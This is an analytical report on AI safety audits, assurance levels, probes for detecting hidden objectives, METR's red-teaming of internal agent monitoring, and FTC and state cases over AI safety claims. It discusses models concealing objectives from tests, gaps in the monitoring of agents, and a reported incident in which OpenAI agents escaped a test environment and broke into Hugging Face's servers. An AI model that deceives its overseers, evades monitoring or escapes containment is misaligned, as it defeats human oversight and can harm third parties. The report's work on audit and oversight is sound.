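Audits differ in how much they can prove, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs in this table are their rough estimates.

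| Level of confidence | Duration | What auditors can use | What they could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a system through the API, with filters on or off, and some internal documents | Any deliberate concealment, and gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals, sample logs, decision records and interviews across departments | Problems in areas they didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
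| AAL-3, high | Several years | All weights and training data, with authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The proposal recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It suggests, for example, counting a company as leading if, in the past year, it has produced a system within three months of the state of the art.

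At AAL-1, auditors rely largely on what the company tells them. They might report that they found no evidence in three weeks of testing that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack, without establishing that customers get the same model. At AAL-2, the lowest level that provides a chain of custody, auditors repeat a sample of the vendor's own tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one in use.

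Neither level would reliably catch a vendor that set out to deceive its auditors. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are meant to catch such vendors, but Brundage and colleagues thought neither was feasible yet. They guessed that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

Many of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, and would probably get more work if companies adopted it. Independent estimates of the costs and dates are therefore desirable, though this is no reason to dismiss the proposal, which openly describes what each level can miss.

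### How an audit goes out of date

If an auditor inspects Helper in June and the vendor raises its filter's threshold in July, the June report will mislead a hospital that reads it in August. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift and warn that it can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks.

One proposal is to inspect each part of a company about as often as it changes. Auditors might review management and safety culture once or twice a year, and examine training runs and releases as they happen. Software would continuously monitor the parts that change fastest, such as the API's behaviour. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and would lapse or drop to a lower level if one of them changed materially.

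This would work well for a setting like Helper's threshold, because a program can compare the current value with the one on the certificate. It is harder to apply to gradual changes in a model's answers, because the limit for a "material" change is still unsettled. If the limit is too high, a vendor could weaken a safeguard in several small steps without losing its certificate.

An auditor also can't list the model version as a condition if she doesn't know it. In Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired companies that use AI with specialist testers, one tester wasn't told which version of a model it was testing. The tester's results may have helped the company at the time, but nobody could later use them to tell whether the same model was still running.

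### Whether tests can show that a danger is absent

Some claims may be beyond the reach of ordinary testing, however recent the test. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue this about claims that a model has no hidden objectives, won't deceive its overseers or lacks the early signs of escaping human control. The argument has three premises:

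1. Laws and official guidelines increasingly call for evidence about such properties.
2. The evidence they accept consists mostly of tests of a model's behaviour and documents written by the developer.
3. A model that hides an objective during testing produces the same test record as a model that has no such objective.

If all three are true, regulators are accepting evidence that can't support the claims. Seth and Sankarapu limit the argument to this kind of claim, and think behavioural tests are often adequate for claims about bias, robustness or narrow abilities.

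To support the first two premises, they examined 21 laws, guidelines and company frameworks. For each one, they recorded what it explicitly requires, what would have to be true of the model for the requirement to make sense, what evidence it accepts, and how much access that evidence depends on. They then colour-coded the claims by whether independent evaluators could check them with their usual access: green if they routinely could, amber if they could do so partly or with better access, and red if they would need access they don't normally get. None of the 21 was green for all its claims. Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit, came closest, because it mostly covers things testers can measure from outside.

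The coding is the weakest part of the paper. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that it depends partly on their judgement of what evaluators should be able to obtain, and that they checked only four of the 21 rows against the primary text. One of the four was SB 53, the California law in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. SB 53 allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the paper says it has none.

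The paper also rates SB 53 red and the EU's rules for the most powerful general-purpose models amber, although it lists the same kinds of accepted evidence for both. The ratings differ because of what Seth and Sankarapu think each law implies. They say SB 53 explicitly requires developers to report how they assessed catastrophic risks and to disclose serious incidents, but they treat the absence of hidden objectives only as an implicit assumption of the law. A developer could comply by honestly reporting that it doesn't know whether its model has hidden objectives.

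This weakens the first premise, but the third still matters whenever a vendor chooses to claim that its model has no hidden aims. The third premise is strictly true only of a model that hides its objective perfectly. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 10% chance that Helper has a hidden objective. If such a model would pass every test with probability h, and a model without one would always pass, then the chance that Helper has a hidden objective after it passes is

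0.1h / (0.1h + 0.9).

Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and the model then passes a behavioural test that every model without one would pass. Let h be the chance that a model with a hidden objective would also pass. If h is 1, the inspector's estimate stays at 10%, so the inspector has learned nothing. If h is 0.5, the estimate falls to about 5%, and if h is 0.1, to about 1%. Behavioural tests are therefore useful if models with hidden objectives sometimes fail them, but nobody knows h for a new model.

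Researchers can estimate h by training models to have hidden objectives and asking teams to find them. Seth and Sankarapu describe one such experiment, in which teams with tools for studying a model's internals did much better than a team without access to the training data. This is good evidence that inside access helps. But a planted objective may be easier or harder to find than one that arose by accident, so the teams' success rate may not carry over to a commercial model.

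One of the most promising tools is a linear probe, a simple classifier that looks for a concept such as deception in the numbers a model calculates while it writes. In one study that the paper cites, probes caught between 95% and 99% of deceptive responses in realistic scenarios, with false alarms on 1% of honest ones. In a product where deception is rare, however, most flags would be false. If ten of 100,000 responses were deceptive, a probe this accurate would catch nine or ten and also flag about 1,000 honest ones. An inspector could review that many responses, but she couldn't treat a flag as proof. The probe might also miss kinds of deception unlike those in its training examples.

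Seth and Sankarapu therefore don't claim that studying a model's internals can close the gap yet. They propose a voluntary trial in which the vendor backs a claim with three kinds of evidence:

- a linear probe that detects when the relevant behaviour is at stake
- an experiment showing that the behaviour weakens when someone disables particular parts of the model
- a comparison showing that the relevant structure appeared during safety training

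An outside verifier would try to reproduce the results inside protected hardware, check them against minimum scores that the vendor couldn't lower, and publish the outcome even if the attempt failed.

The trial would be useful, but its main example is a claim that a model refuses to give detailed help with making bioweapons, which testers can already check by sending requests. The rules also exclude any claim that testers can't settle using held-out examples, which seems to rule out a general claim that a model has no hidden objectives. The trial could show why a model refuses, and so give more confidence that it will keep refusing in new situations, but it wouldn't settle the question that the paper starts with. Seth and Sankarapu think parts of the trial are feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not the full set of experiments for models with more than 400 billion.

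Inside access also gives inspectors other kinds of evidence. They can look for training data or rewards that might have produced a hidden objective. They can also read the model's reasoning, which is useful if training hasn't taught the model to conceal things there. Each check lowers h, but none brings it to zero.

### METR's work at Anthropic and OpenAI

Inspectors have recently had more access than AAL-1 calls for, though only for short periods. In March, METR (2026) reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. The attacks exposed several vulnerabilities, but none that severely undermined the major claims in Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6.

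*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a similar exercise at OpenAI, which ran from July 21 to August 11. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research examined the system OpenAI uses to watch for misaligned behaviour by AI agents inside the company. They could read OpenAI's internal code and documents and its monitors' instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They found gaps in the monitoring and estimated that only about 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

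OpenAI has since said that it patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system that starts with probes of the model's internal activity and ends with a human response. The company says it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. METR has not evaluated the fixes.

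Inspection findings can also go out of date quickly. Rein and Kaufman examined OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on or before July 21, and left out changes the company was already making. By the time METR published its account on October 22, the findings were three months old. They still gave OpenAI specific faults to fix and gave outsiders a baseline for later inspections. But outsiders must rely on OpenAI's own statements to know how much of its traffic is monitored today.

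David Rein, who worked on the OpenAI exercise, also carried out the one at Anthropic. An inspector who has seen two companies' systems can recognise weaknesses they share. His involvement in both is also a sign of how few people do this work, and if they all tend to overlook the same kind of fault, there may be no one else to catch it.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 9, about two weeks before METR published its findings on the monitoring, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The reasons for the firings are disputed, and part of the dispute concerns the researchers' contact with outside inspectors.

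According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called the violations a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company didn't say publicly what information was involved or what the researchers had done with it.

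The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and that he got no further details. He said talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an incident, disclosed in July, in which its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

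Both accounts may be partly true. Korbak could have been doing his job by talking to METR and still have shared something that OpenAI's policies didn't allow, or OpenAI could have applied a vague policy unusually strictly because it disliked what he told METR. To know what happened, outsiders would need to see the policy, the messages and METR's agreement with OpenAI, and none of these has come out in the dispute.

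Whoever is right, the firings could make later inspections less informative. Inspectors depend on employees to tell them which documents exist and where practice differs from policy. An employee who has seen colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute over contact with an inspector may answer only the question asked. The researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety. A written agreement could reduce the problem by stating in advance what employees may tell inspectors and requiring that disputes go to someone other than the employee's manager. Whistleblower laws may also protect some disclosures.

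### New York City's bias audits

A law requiring inspections doesn't guarantee that many will happen. In July 2023, New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, which covers software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. Employers who use such a tool must have an independent auditor check it for race and sex bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

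The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate for the group selected most often. If a tool selects 30 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. In US discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign. Local Law 144 doesn't set a passing score, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool.

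*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (under 5%) and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used software to score candidates, and the law gives employers wide discretion to decide whether their tools are covered. An employer can reasonably conclude that a tool isn't covered if its staff give the score little weight, and outsiders can't see how much weight they give it.

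This discretion also makes the published results hard to interpret. Nearly all the audits that the students found reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have stopped using the tool or decided that it wasn't covered.

*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), based on 16 interviews with people involved in the audits, found that auditors had trouble getting the data they needed and that people in the field disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

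The city did little to find violations. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's office published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The auditors also made test calls about the hiring software to the city's 311 helpline, and three-quarters didn't reach the right place. Even with a perfect helpline, a system that relies on applicants' complaints would miss most violations, because few applicants are likely to know that software rejected them.

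Local Law 144 covers only one kind of software, and inspecting a company like OpenAI would be very different. But a law on AI safety audits could fail in the same way if it let vendors decide which of their systems it covers. A public list of every system that vendors declare exempt, with their reasons, would at least let outsiders tell whether a system without an audit was declared exempt or had missed a required audit. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028.

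### Who pays, who sets the scope and who can publish

Companies in most industries pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to please them. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence if it supplies more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. Under a 10% limit, a firm needs at least ten clients. Few companies build leading AI models, so a firm that audited only those companies would struggle to meet the limit. It could take on other clients, or the money could come from another source, such as a shared fund. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent research on such alternatives.

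METR avoids part of the problem by accepting no payment for its risk assessments. However, it does use access and tokens (free use of the models) from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. A company that disliked a report could still refuse METR access the next time.

METR is unusually open about how this affected its four-company report. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusions, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. Such comparisons would have helped a buyer choosing between OpenAI and Anthropic.

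The companies had no right to approve the final report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements. But they could redact or anonymise their own non-public information, and METR disclosed redactions only when it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also leave the project without the public finding out, as long as it left before approving the use of its information. Four companies finished, but readers can't tell whether another dropped out after seeing its results. Announcing the participants at the start would solve this, though some companies might then refuse to join.

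Brundage and colleagues would be stricter. If a company refused access without a good reason, auditors would treat the refusal as evidence against it. Auditors would also choose their own methods and could widen the inspection if they found something unexpected. When METR investigated the Hugging Face incident, it planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the data it got was too limited, and OpenAI invited it back twice. The extra visits improved the report, but METR could make them only because OpenAI allowed it.

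Even an independent inspector may have to rely on evidence that readers can't see. Anthropic shared a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assessed part of an Anthropic risk report. METR tried to mark each place where non-public evidence had influenced its conclusions, so readers could see which conclusions depended on evidence they couldn't check. At OpenAI, the full findings on monitoring went into a 61-page internal report for the company's researchers and security staff, while the public got a shorter account.

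### Secrecy and cost

Vendors have good reasons to limit what inspectors take away. A stolen copy of a model's weights can be used without the vendor's safeguards, and a detailed description of a monitoring system could help someone evade it. An inspector who works for several companies might also accidentally carry one company's methods to another.

Companies in other industries face similar risks when they plan a merger. They often let a "clean team" study confidential records, and keep its members away from decisions in which the information would give them an unfair advantage. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could work on the vendor's premises or on monitored computers, under contracts with penalties for leaks. They could also divide the work, so that the person who examines the weights never sees the security plans. Dividing the work protects secrets, but a fault that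 involves both the model and its security may be visible only to someone who has seen both.

Inspectors need to keep some secrets from the vendor too, especially their test questions. Under the proposal, vendors would promise not to view, keep or train on the questions without the inspector's consent, and the tests would run where the vendor can't watch.

The largest companies can probably afford these audits. A vendor that released six major models a year and had an AAL-1 audit of each would pay between $1.8 million and $3.6 million at the proposal's prices, plus the time its engineers spend answering questions. That is small compared with what a leading developer spends on training the models, but it could be a serious burden for a smaller company with a model just inside the one-year limit. Delay may worry the leading companies more than the fee, since a two-month audit could hold up a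 release while a competitor that skipped the audit went ahead.

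## Safety claims in enforcement cases and lawsuits

METR could go back to OpenAI for more data only because OpenAI invited it. Government investigators can demand internal test results, emails and sales material without an invitation, and can question a company's staff under oath.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal law against deceiving consumers, and state attorneys general enforce similar state laws. The FTC often gathers evidence with civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena it can send before suing. A company can ask the FTC to narrow a demand, and if the company refuses to comply, the FTC can ask a court to enforce the demand. If the commissioners then have "reason to believe" that the company is breaking the law, they can file a complaint.

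Companies often settle at that stage by accepting an order that limits what they can do or say, usually without admitting the allegations. Anyone can read the complaint and the order, but the FTC generally keeps the company's documents confidential. Outsiders therefore learn mainly what the investigators chose to put in the complaint, and no judge has tested those allegations.

### Evidence before advertising

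Under US law, a company must have a reasonable basis for an objective advertising claim before making it. Lawyers call this the substantiation rule. An objective claim is one that evidence could support or refute, such as "detects 98% of AI-written text". The rule doesn't apply to boasts, such as "the assistant you'll love".

How much evidence a company needs depends on the claim. The FTC considers the type of product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of obtaining evidence, and what experts in the field would expect. If an advertisement mentions a particular kind of evidence, as in "independent tests show", the company must have at least that kind of evidence.

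The rule makes an investigator's job much easier than a tester's. Suppose Helper's vendor advertises that its filter blocks 99% of malware requests but has never measured the rate. A tester would need to send hundreds of requests to challenge the figure. An investigator can ask for the test results, and if there are none, the vendor has broken the rule even if the true rate later turns out to be 99%.

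However, the rule doesn't require a company to publish its evidence, so a claim can be lawful even if no customer can check it. Developers may have good unpublished evidence for some of the safety claims that Mahule graded as unsubstantiated.

### Evolv's weapons scanners

In November 2024, the FTC accused Evolv Technologies of making false claims about its Express scanners, which use AI to look for weapons as people walk through. More than 800 schools in 40 states had them. According to the FTC, Evolv advertised that the scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors.

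In October 2022, an Evolv scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. School officials raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%. If that means half of the harmless people scanned set off an alarm, a school with 1,000 students would have to search about 500 of them every morning. Evolv introduced another setting in 2023 to catch more knives, but told customers that scanners using it would still miss some, cause more false alarms and perhaps require more staff.

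A chatbot's filter has the same trade-off. If a vendor advertises the block rate from a strict setting and the false alarm rate from a loose one, both figures can be accurate even though no customer gets both at once.

The FTC also objected to how Evolv described an outside test. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, explains that Evolv promoted a report by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security as the work of a "fully independent third party". The FTC alleged that Evolv had helped design the experiment, worked with the center to remove negative information from the report, and sponsored lunches at the center's conferences. A school could not have told from the report that information was missing.

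The settlement prohibited Evolv from misrepresenting its scanners' performance or any test results. It also let certain schools cancel contracts they had signed between April 2022 and June 2023. Evolv didn't have to refund past payments. Ferguson explains that the Supreme Court had ruled that the FTC could get only injunctions, not money, under the section of the law it was using. Another commissioner thought even the right to cancel went too far.

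### IntelliVision's claim of zero bias

In December 2024, the FTC brought a case against IntelliVision, whose face recognition software runs in home security systems. IntelliVision had claimed that its software had "zero gender or racial bias", had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market, and could not be fooled by a photo or video. The FTC alleged that the company lacked evidence for any of these claims.

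A claim of zero bias is almost impossible to support, because even a tiny difference between groups would make it false. Suppose a company tests its software on 1,000 men and 1,000 women and finds ten mistakes in each group. At 95% confidence, that result is compatible with a true gap of almost one percentage point, nearly as large as the 1% error rate. The company could honestly report the measured gap and its margin of error instead.

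IntelliVision had also said that it trained its software on millions of faces, a number customers would have had no way to check. According to the FTC, it had images of only about 100,000 people and used technology to create variants of those images. Such variants can help software handle poor lighting or odd angles, but they don't add new people.

Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* reports that test results from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, undermined IntelliVision's claims. NIST publishes its face recognition results, so a careful buyer could have compared them with the company's advertising.

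The FTC made the order final in January 2025. The order bars IntelliVision from making claims about accuracy, bias or resistance to spoofing without competent and reliable testing to support them. When the FTC announced the settlement, each violation of a final order could cost a company up to $51,744.

### Workado's AI-text detector

Workado marketed a detector as 98% accurate at telling AI writing from human writing. When the FTC announced its case against the company in April 2025, it said independent testing had found the detector 53% accurate on general-purpose content, where a coin toss would average 50%.

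The 98% figure may have come from testing the detector on text unlike what customers gave it. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the model behind the detector had been trained to classify only academic writing, while Workado's customers mostly gave it marketing content. CyberScoop reports that Workado hadn't built or trained the model, which came from Hugging Face. Accuracy measured on academic writing would be a poor guide to the detector's accuracy on customers' texts.

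Any customer could have caught this by testing the detector on about 20 texts of known origin. A detector with 98% accuracy would get three or more wrong in fewer than one in 100 such tests. At 53% accuracy, it would get about nine wrong, and almost never fewer than three.

The FTC later approved a final order that lets Workado advertise its detectors' accuracy only if it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes the claim. Workado must also keep that evidence, notify customers and report to the FTC. The proposed order also required Workado to post a description of the evidence on its website no later than a day after making a claim, so that customers could judge the evidence without waiting for an investigation.

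### Pieces Technologies' error rate

Texas investigated Pieces Technologies' claim of fewer than one severe hallucination per 100,000, which is much harder to test. At least four major Texas hospitals were using the company's software to summarise patients' conditions for staff. In September 2024, the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with Pieces and said an investigation had found its accuracy claims deceptive.

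The announcement sounds more conclusive than the settlement. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* reports that Texas called the hallucination rate "likely inaccurate" and alleged that the claims "may have violated" its consumer protection law. Troutman Pepper (2024) notes that, in the agreement, Pieces denied any violation. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it had stated its rate accurately and that the state's press release misrepresented the agreement.

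Pieces' error rate is hard to interpret partly because it is unclear whether the company counted errors per summary or per statement. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company had recently announced its 5.4 millionth inpatient summary. One severe error per 100,000 summaries would mean 54 severe errors in total. One per 100,000 statements would mean 2,700 if each summary contained 50 statements.

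The company's method could also miss errors. According to Healthcare Dive, Pieces selected random summaries, had a second AI flag any that might contain a severe hallucination, and sent the flagged ones to a physician. If the second AI caught only half of the severe hallucinations, the measured rate would be half the true rate. To estimate how many it missed, physicians would also have to read a sample of the summaries it hadn't flagged.

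Under its settlement with Texas, Pieces must clearly explain what its figures mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them. The agreement lasts five years, but Texas can end it after one year if Pieces asks. Texas didn't fine Pieces or require it to publish a corrected rate, so hospitals still don't know from the case how often the software makes severe errors.

### Whether the orders still stand

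In December 2025, the FTC set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, which sells AI writing tools. The FTC had accused Rytr of providing a service that could help people write fake reviews. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* reports that the FTC concluded that the alleged facts weren't a violation and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. Under President Trump's AI Action Plan, the agency had to review all its existing orders for such burdens.

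Frankfurt Kurnit's *No More Rytr's Block*, a law firm's commentary, warns that few FTC orders should be considered safe, since by its author's count the agency reopened more of them in 2025 than in any earlier year. But the FTC's reasoning in Rytr doesn't fit the Evolv, IntelliVision and Workado cases very well. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) quotes the FTC as objecting to condemning a service because it "potentially could be used in a problematic manner". Those three cases concerned the companies' own advertising rather than what customers might do with their products.

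Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, also fully supported the Evolv order when he was a commissioner. The case summary in the FTC's *Evolv Technologies* mentioned no change to that order as of September 2026. The summaries in the FTC's *In the Matter of Intellivision Technologies Corp* and *Workado, LLC* mentioned no changes to the orders in those cases as of January 2026.

The FTC is still bringing cases about false AI claims. In August 2026, the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 over a marketing service called "Active Listening". The firms had allegedly lied to business customers about what the service's AI could do.

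### The FTC's investigation of AI developers

The settled cases involved fairly small companies with narrow products. In September 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over potential risks to consumers. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* says the agency opened the investigation in the summer.

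On October 14, the FTC sent civil investigative demands to Anthropic and OpenAI, which a spokesperson confirmed to CBS News the next day. Curi (2026) reports in *Scoop*, citing a person familiar with the investigation, that each demand is more than 50 pages long. The FTC asked for marketing materials and documents about security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It also planned to make top executives testify.

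Investigators in a deception case have good reason to ask for safeguard records and marketing together. Suppose Helper's website says that a filter checks every message, and an internal document from the same month lists a group of users whose messages skip it. Together the two could prove deception, though neither would alone. Investigators would want to know whether the people who wrote the website had seen the internal document.

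The investigation also covers METR, according to Semafor's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (2026). Curi reports that the FTC planned to send demands to outside AI organisations later. METR's records could be valuable because they may show what a company allowed it to test and what the company asked it to remove from a report. But if companies expect the FTC to read an evaluator's files, they may share less with evaluators.

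The demands don't mean the FTC has found a violation. It may close the investigation without suing anyone, in which case the public might never see the documents.

### Eight states' suits against OpenAI

On the same day, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), they mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims about products that were harmful. The states also say that OpenAI falsely called ChatGPT "trustworthy and reliable". Nebraska's attorney general accused OpenAI of "misleading the public into believing that ChatGPT is a safe tool" when he announced the state's suit, according to KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026).

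The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged suicide and violence, reinforced delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. They call several of OpenAI's public commitments a façade, including a promise to spend more of its computing power on safety research, which they say it didn't keep. Some complaints also say that users can easily get around ChatGPT's guardrails. Arizona adds that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

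OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT and that "no system can be perfect". *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the company pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and other protections for teenagers, and called for industry-wide policies. OpenAI also told reporters that teens average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. That figure could be accurate and still hide heavy use by a small group. If 3% of teens spent four hours a day and the rest spent eight minutes, the average would be just under 15 minutes.

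Much of the case may depend on what "safe" means. No reasonable parent would take it to mean that ChatGPT never gives a bad answer. Suppose a chatbot has a billion conversations a day and gives dangerous advice in one in ten million of them. That is still 100 times a day, and a state could fill a complaint with real tragedies. To decide whether OpenAI deceived people, a court would need to know how often the harms occur, what OpenAI told parents, and what it knew at the time.

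Internal records are especially important for the last of these. When he announced the Arkansas suit, Attorney General Tim Griffin said OpenAI "knew ChatGPT had significant risks and limitations". A tester can show that ChatGPT gives a harmful answer today, but not that an OpenAI employee warned about such answers before the company called the product safe. Emails and test reports could show such a warning, and the states can demand them as the cases proceed.

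The Arkansas suit also asks for much more than the settled cases provided. The state wants the court to stop OpenAI from testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*). If the court agreed, the monitors would have access that OpenAI couldn't withdraw. The request is drastic for a consumer protection case, and the court may well refuse it.

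Florida had sued OpenAI in June. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) says that Florida made similar claims about the marketing of ChatGPT as safe. Stan reports that in September Florida asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development during the case. Nine state courts may therefore consider many of the same claims and could reach different conclusions.

### What legal evidence is worth

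The settled cases included some claims that customers could have checked and others that they couldn't:

| Advertised claim | Evidence that could test it | Who could have obtained it |
|---|---|---|
| Evolv's scanner detects all weapons | One missed weapon | A school |
| A "fully independent" group tested the scanner | Messages between Evolv and the group | An investigator or a whistleblower |
| IntelliVision's software is among the most accurate | NIST's test results | Any reader |
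| IntelliVision trained it on millions of faces | Training records | An investigator or an inspector with inside access |
| Workado's detector is 98% accurate | About 20 texts of known origin | Any customer |
| Pieces' software makes under one severe error per 100,000 | A clear definition and about 300,000 clean results | Pieces, or several hospitals together |

Legal powers were most useful for the claims about the independent test and the training data. In the Workado case, the investigation mainly provided a remedy, because a test by a single customer wouldn't have stopped the advertising.

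Legal action is slow. The FTC announced its settlement more than two years after the scanner missed the knife in October 2022. Developers of leading AI models release new ones every few months, so a case of that length would end long after most customers had moved to a newer model. The findings could still show whether a company had been honest about its safeguards, which would help people decide how far to trust its later statements.

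The cases are also a poor guide to which vendors mislead people most. The states say ChatGPT has nearly half the US chatbot market, so it would probably draw more complaints than its competitors even if it were just as safe. The eight suits share lawyers and contain long identical passages, so they are closer to one accusation than to eight independent findings. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, which suggests that politics may affect who sues, though it doesn't make the allegations false.

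A single agency's priorities can also change quickly. The FTC cancelled the Rytr order to help AI innovation, then ten months later sent Anthropic and OpenAI long demands about safety. In 2026 it also proposed a policy warning that companies may deceive consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's answers to comply with state AI laws, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. A vendor could then face a federal complaint for adding a safeguard that a state would penalize it for leaving out. If the FTC's concern is deception, clearly disclosing the safeguard would presumably reduce the risk of a federal complaint.

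### Whether liability makes vendors say less

The substantiation rule penalizes unsupported claims, so the easiest way to comply is often to say less. If a vendor replaces "blocks 99% of malware requests" with "has strong safeguards", it needs much less evidence. Customers benefit if the 99% was invented, but if it came from a good test, they lose a figure they could have checked.

The same incentive applies to admissions. The states' complaints cite OpenAI's disclosures about the agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute likewise arose because OpenAI had published a rule specific enough that someone could accuse the company of breaking it.

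I know of no measurement of this effect, and there are reasons to doubt that it is always large.

After the suits, OpenAI said it would keep sharing details of cases in which its AI misbehaved. Large customers also ask for evidence before they buy, so a vendor with good test results has a commercial reason to publish them.

Leaving out an important fact can also be deceptive. Evolv got into trouble over the outside test partly because it didn't disclose its own role. But a vendor that makes no claim about a safeguard is much harder to sue for deception than one that makes a false claim, which is one reason some laws require companies to report.

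The size of the penalty also affects what vendors publish. Arkansas is seeking $10,000 per violation. If a court counted an advertising campaign as one violation, the fine would be trivial for OpenAI, but if it counted 50,000 misled subscribers separately, the fine would be $500 million. A vendor that fears the larger fine may remove every number from its safety page, including the accurate ones. Courts and regulators could weaken that incentive by penalizing honest, promptly corrected mistakes much less than claims the vendor knew were false.

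## What laws and purchase contracts can require vendors to show

A vendor can lower its risk of a deception case by saying little about its safeguards, unless a law or contract requires it to say more. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to disclose some of their safety work. The state laws deal almost entirely with catastrophes, so a buyer who wants evidence about an everyday safeguard usually has to ask for it in the contract.

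### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million the year before. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), such a company must publish a safety framework and comply with it. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

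That deadline wouldn't have settled the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. On a plain reading, a company could change a rule on Monday, release a model under the new rule on Tuesday, and explain the change four weeks later.

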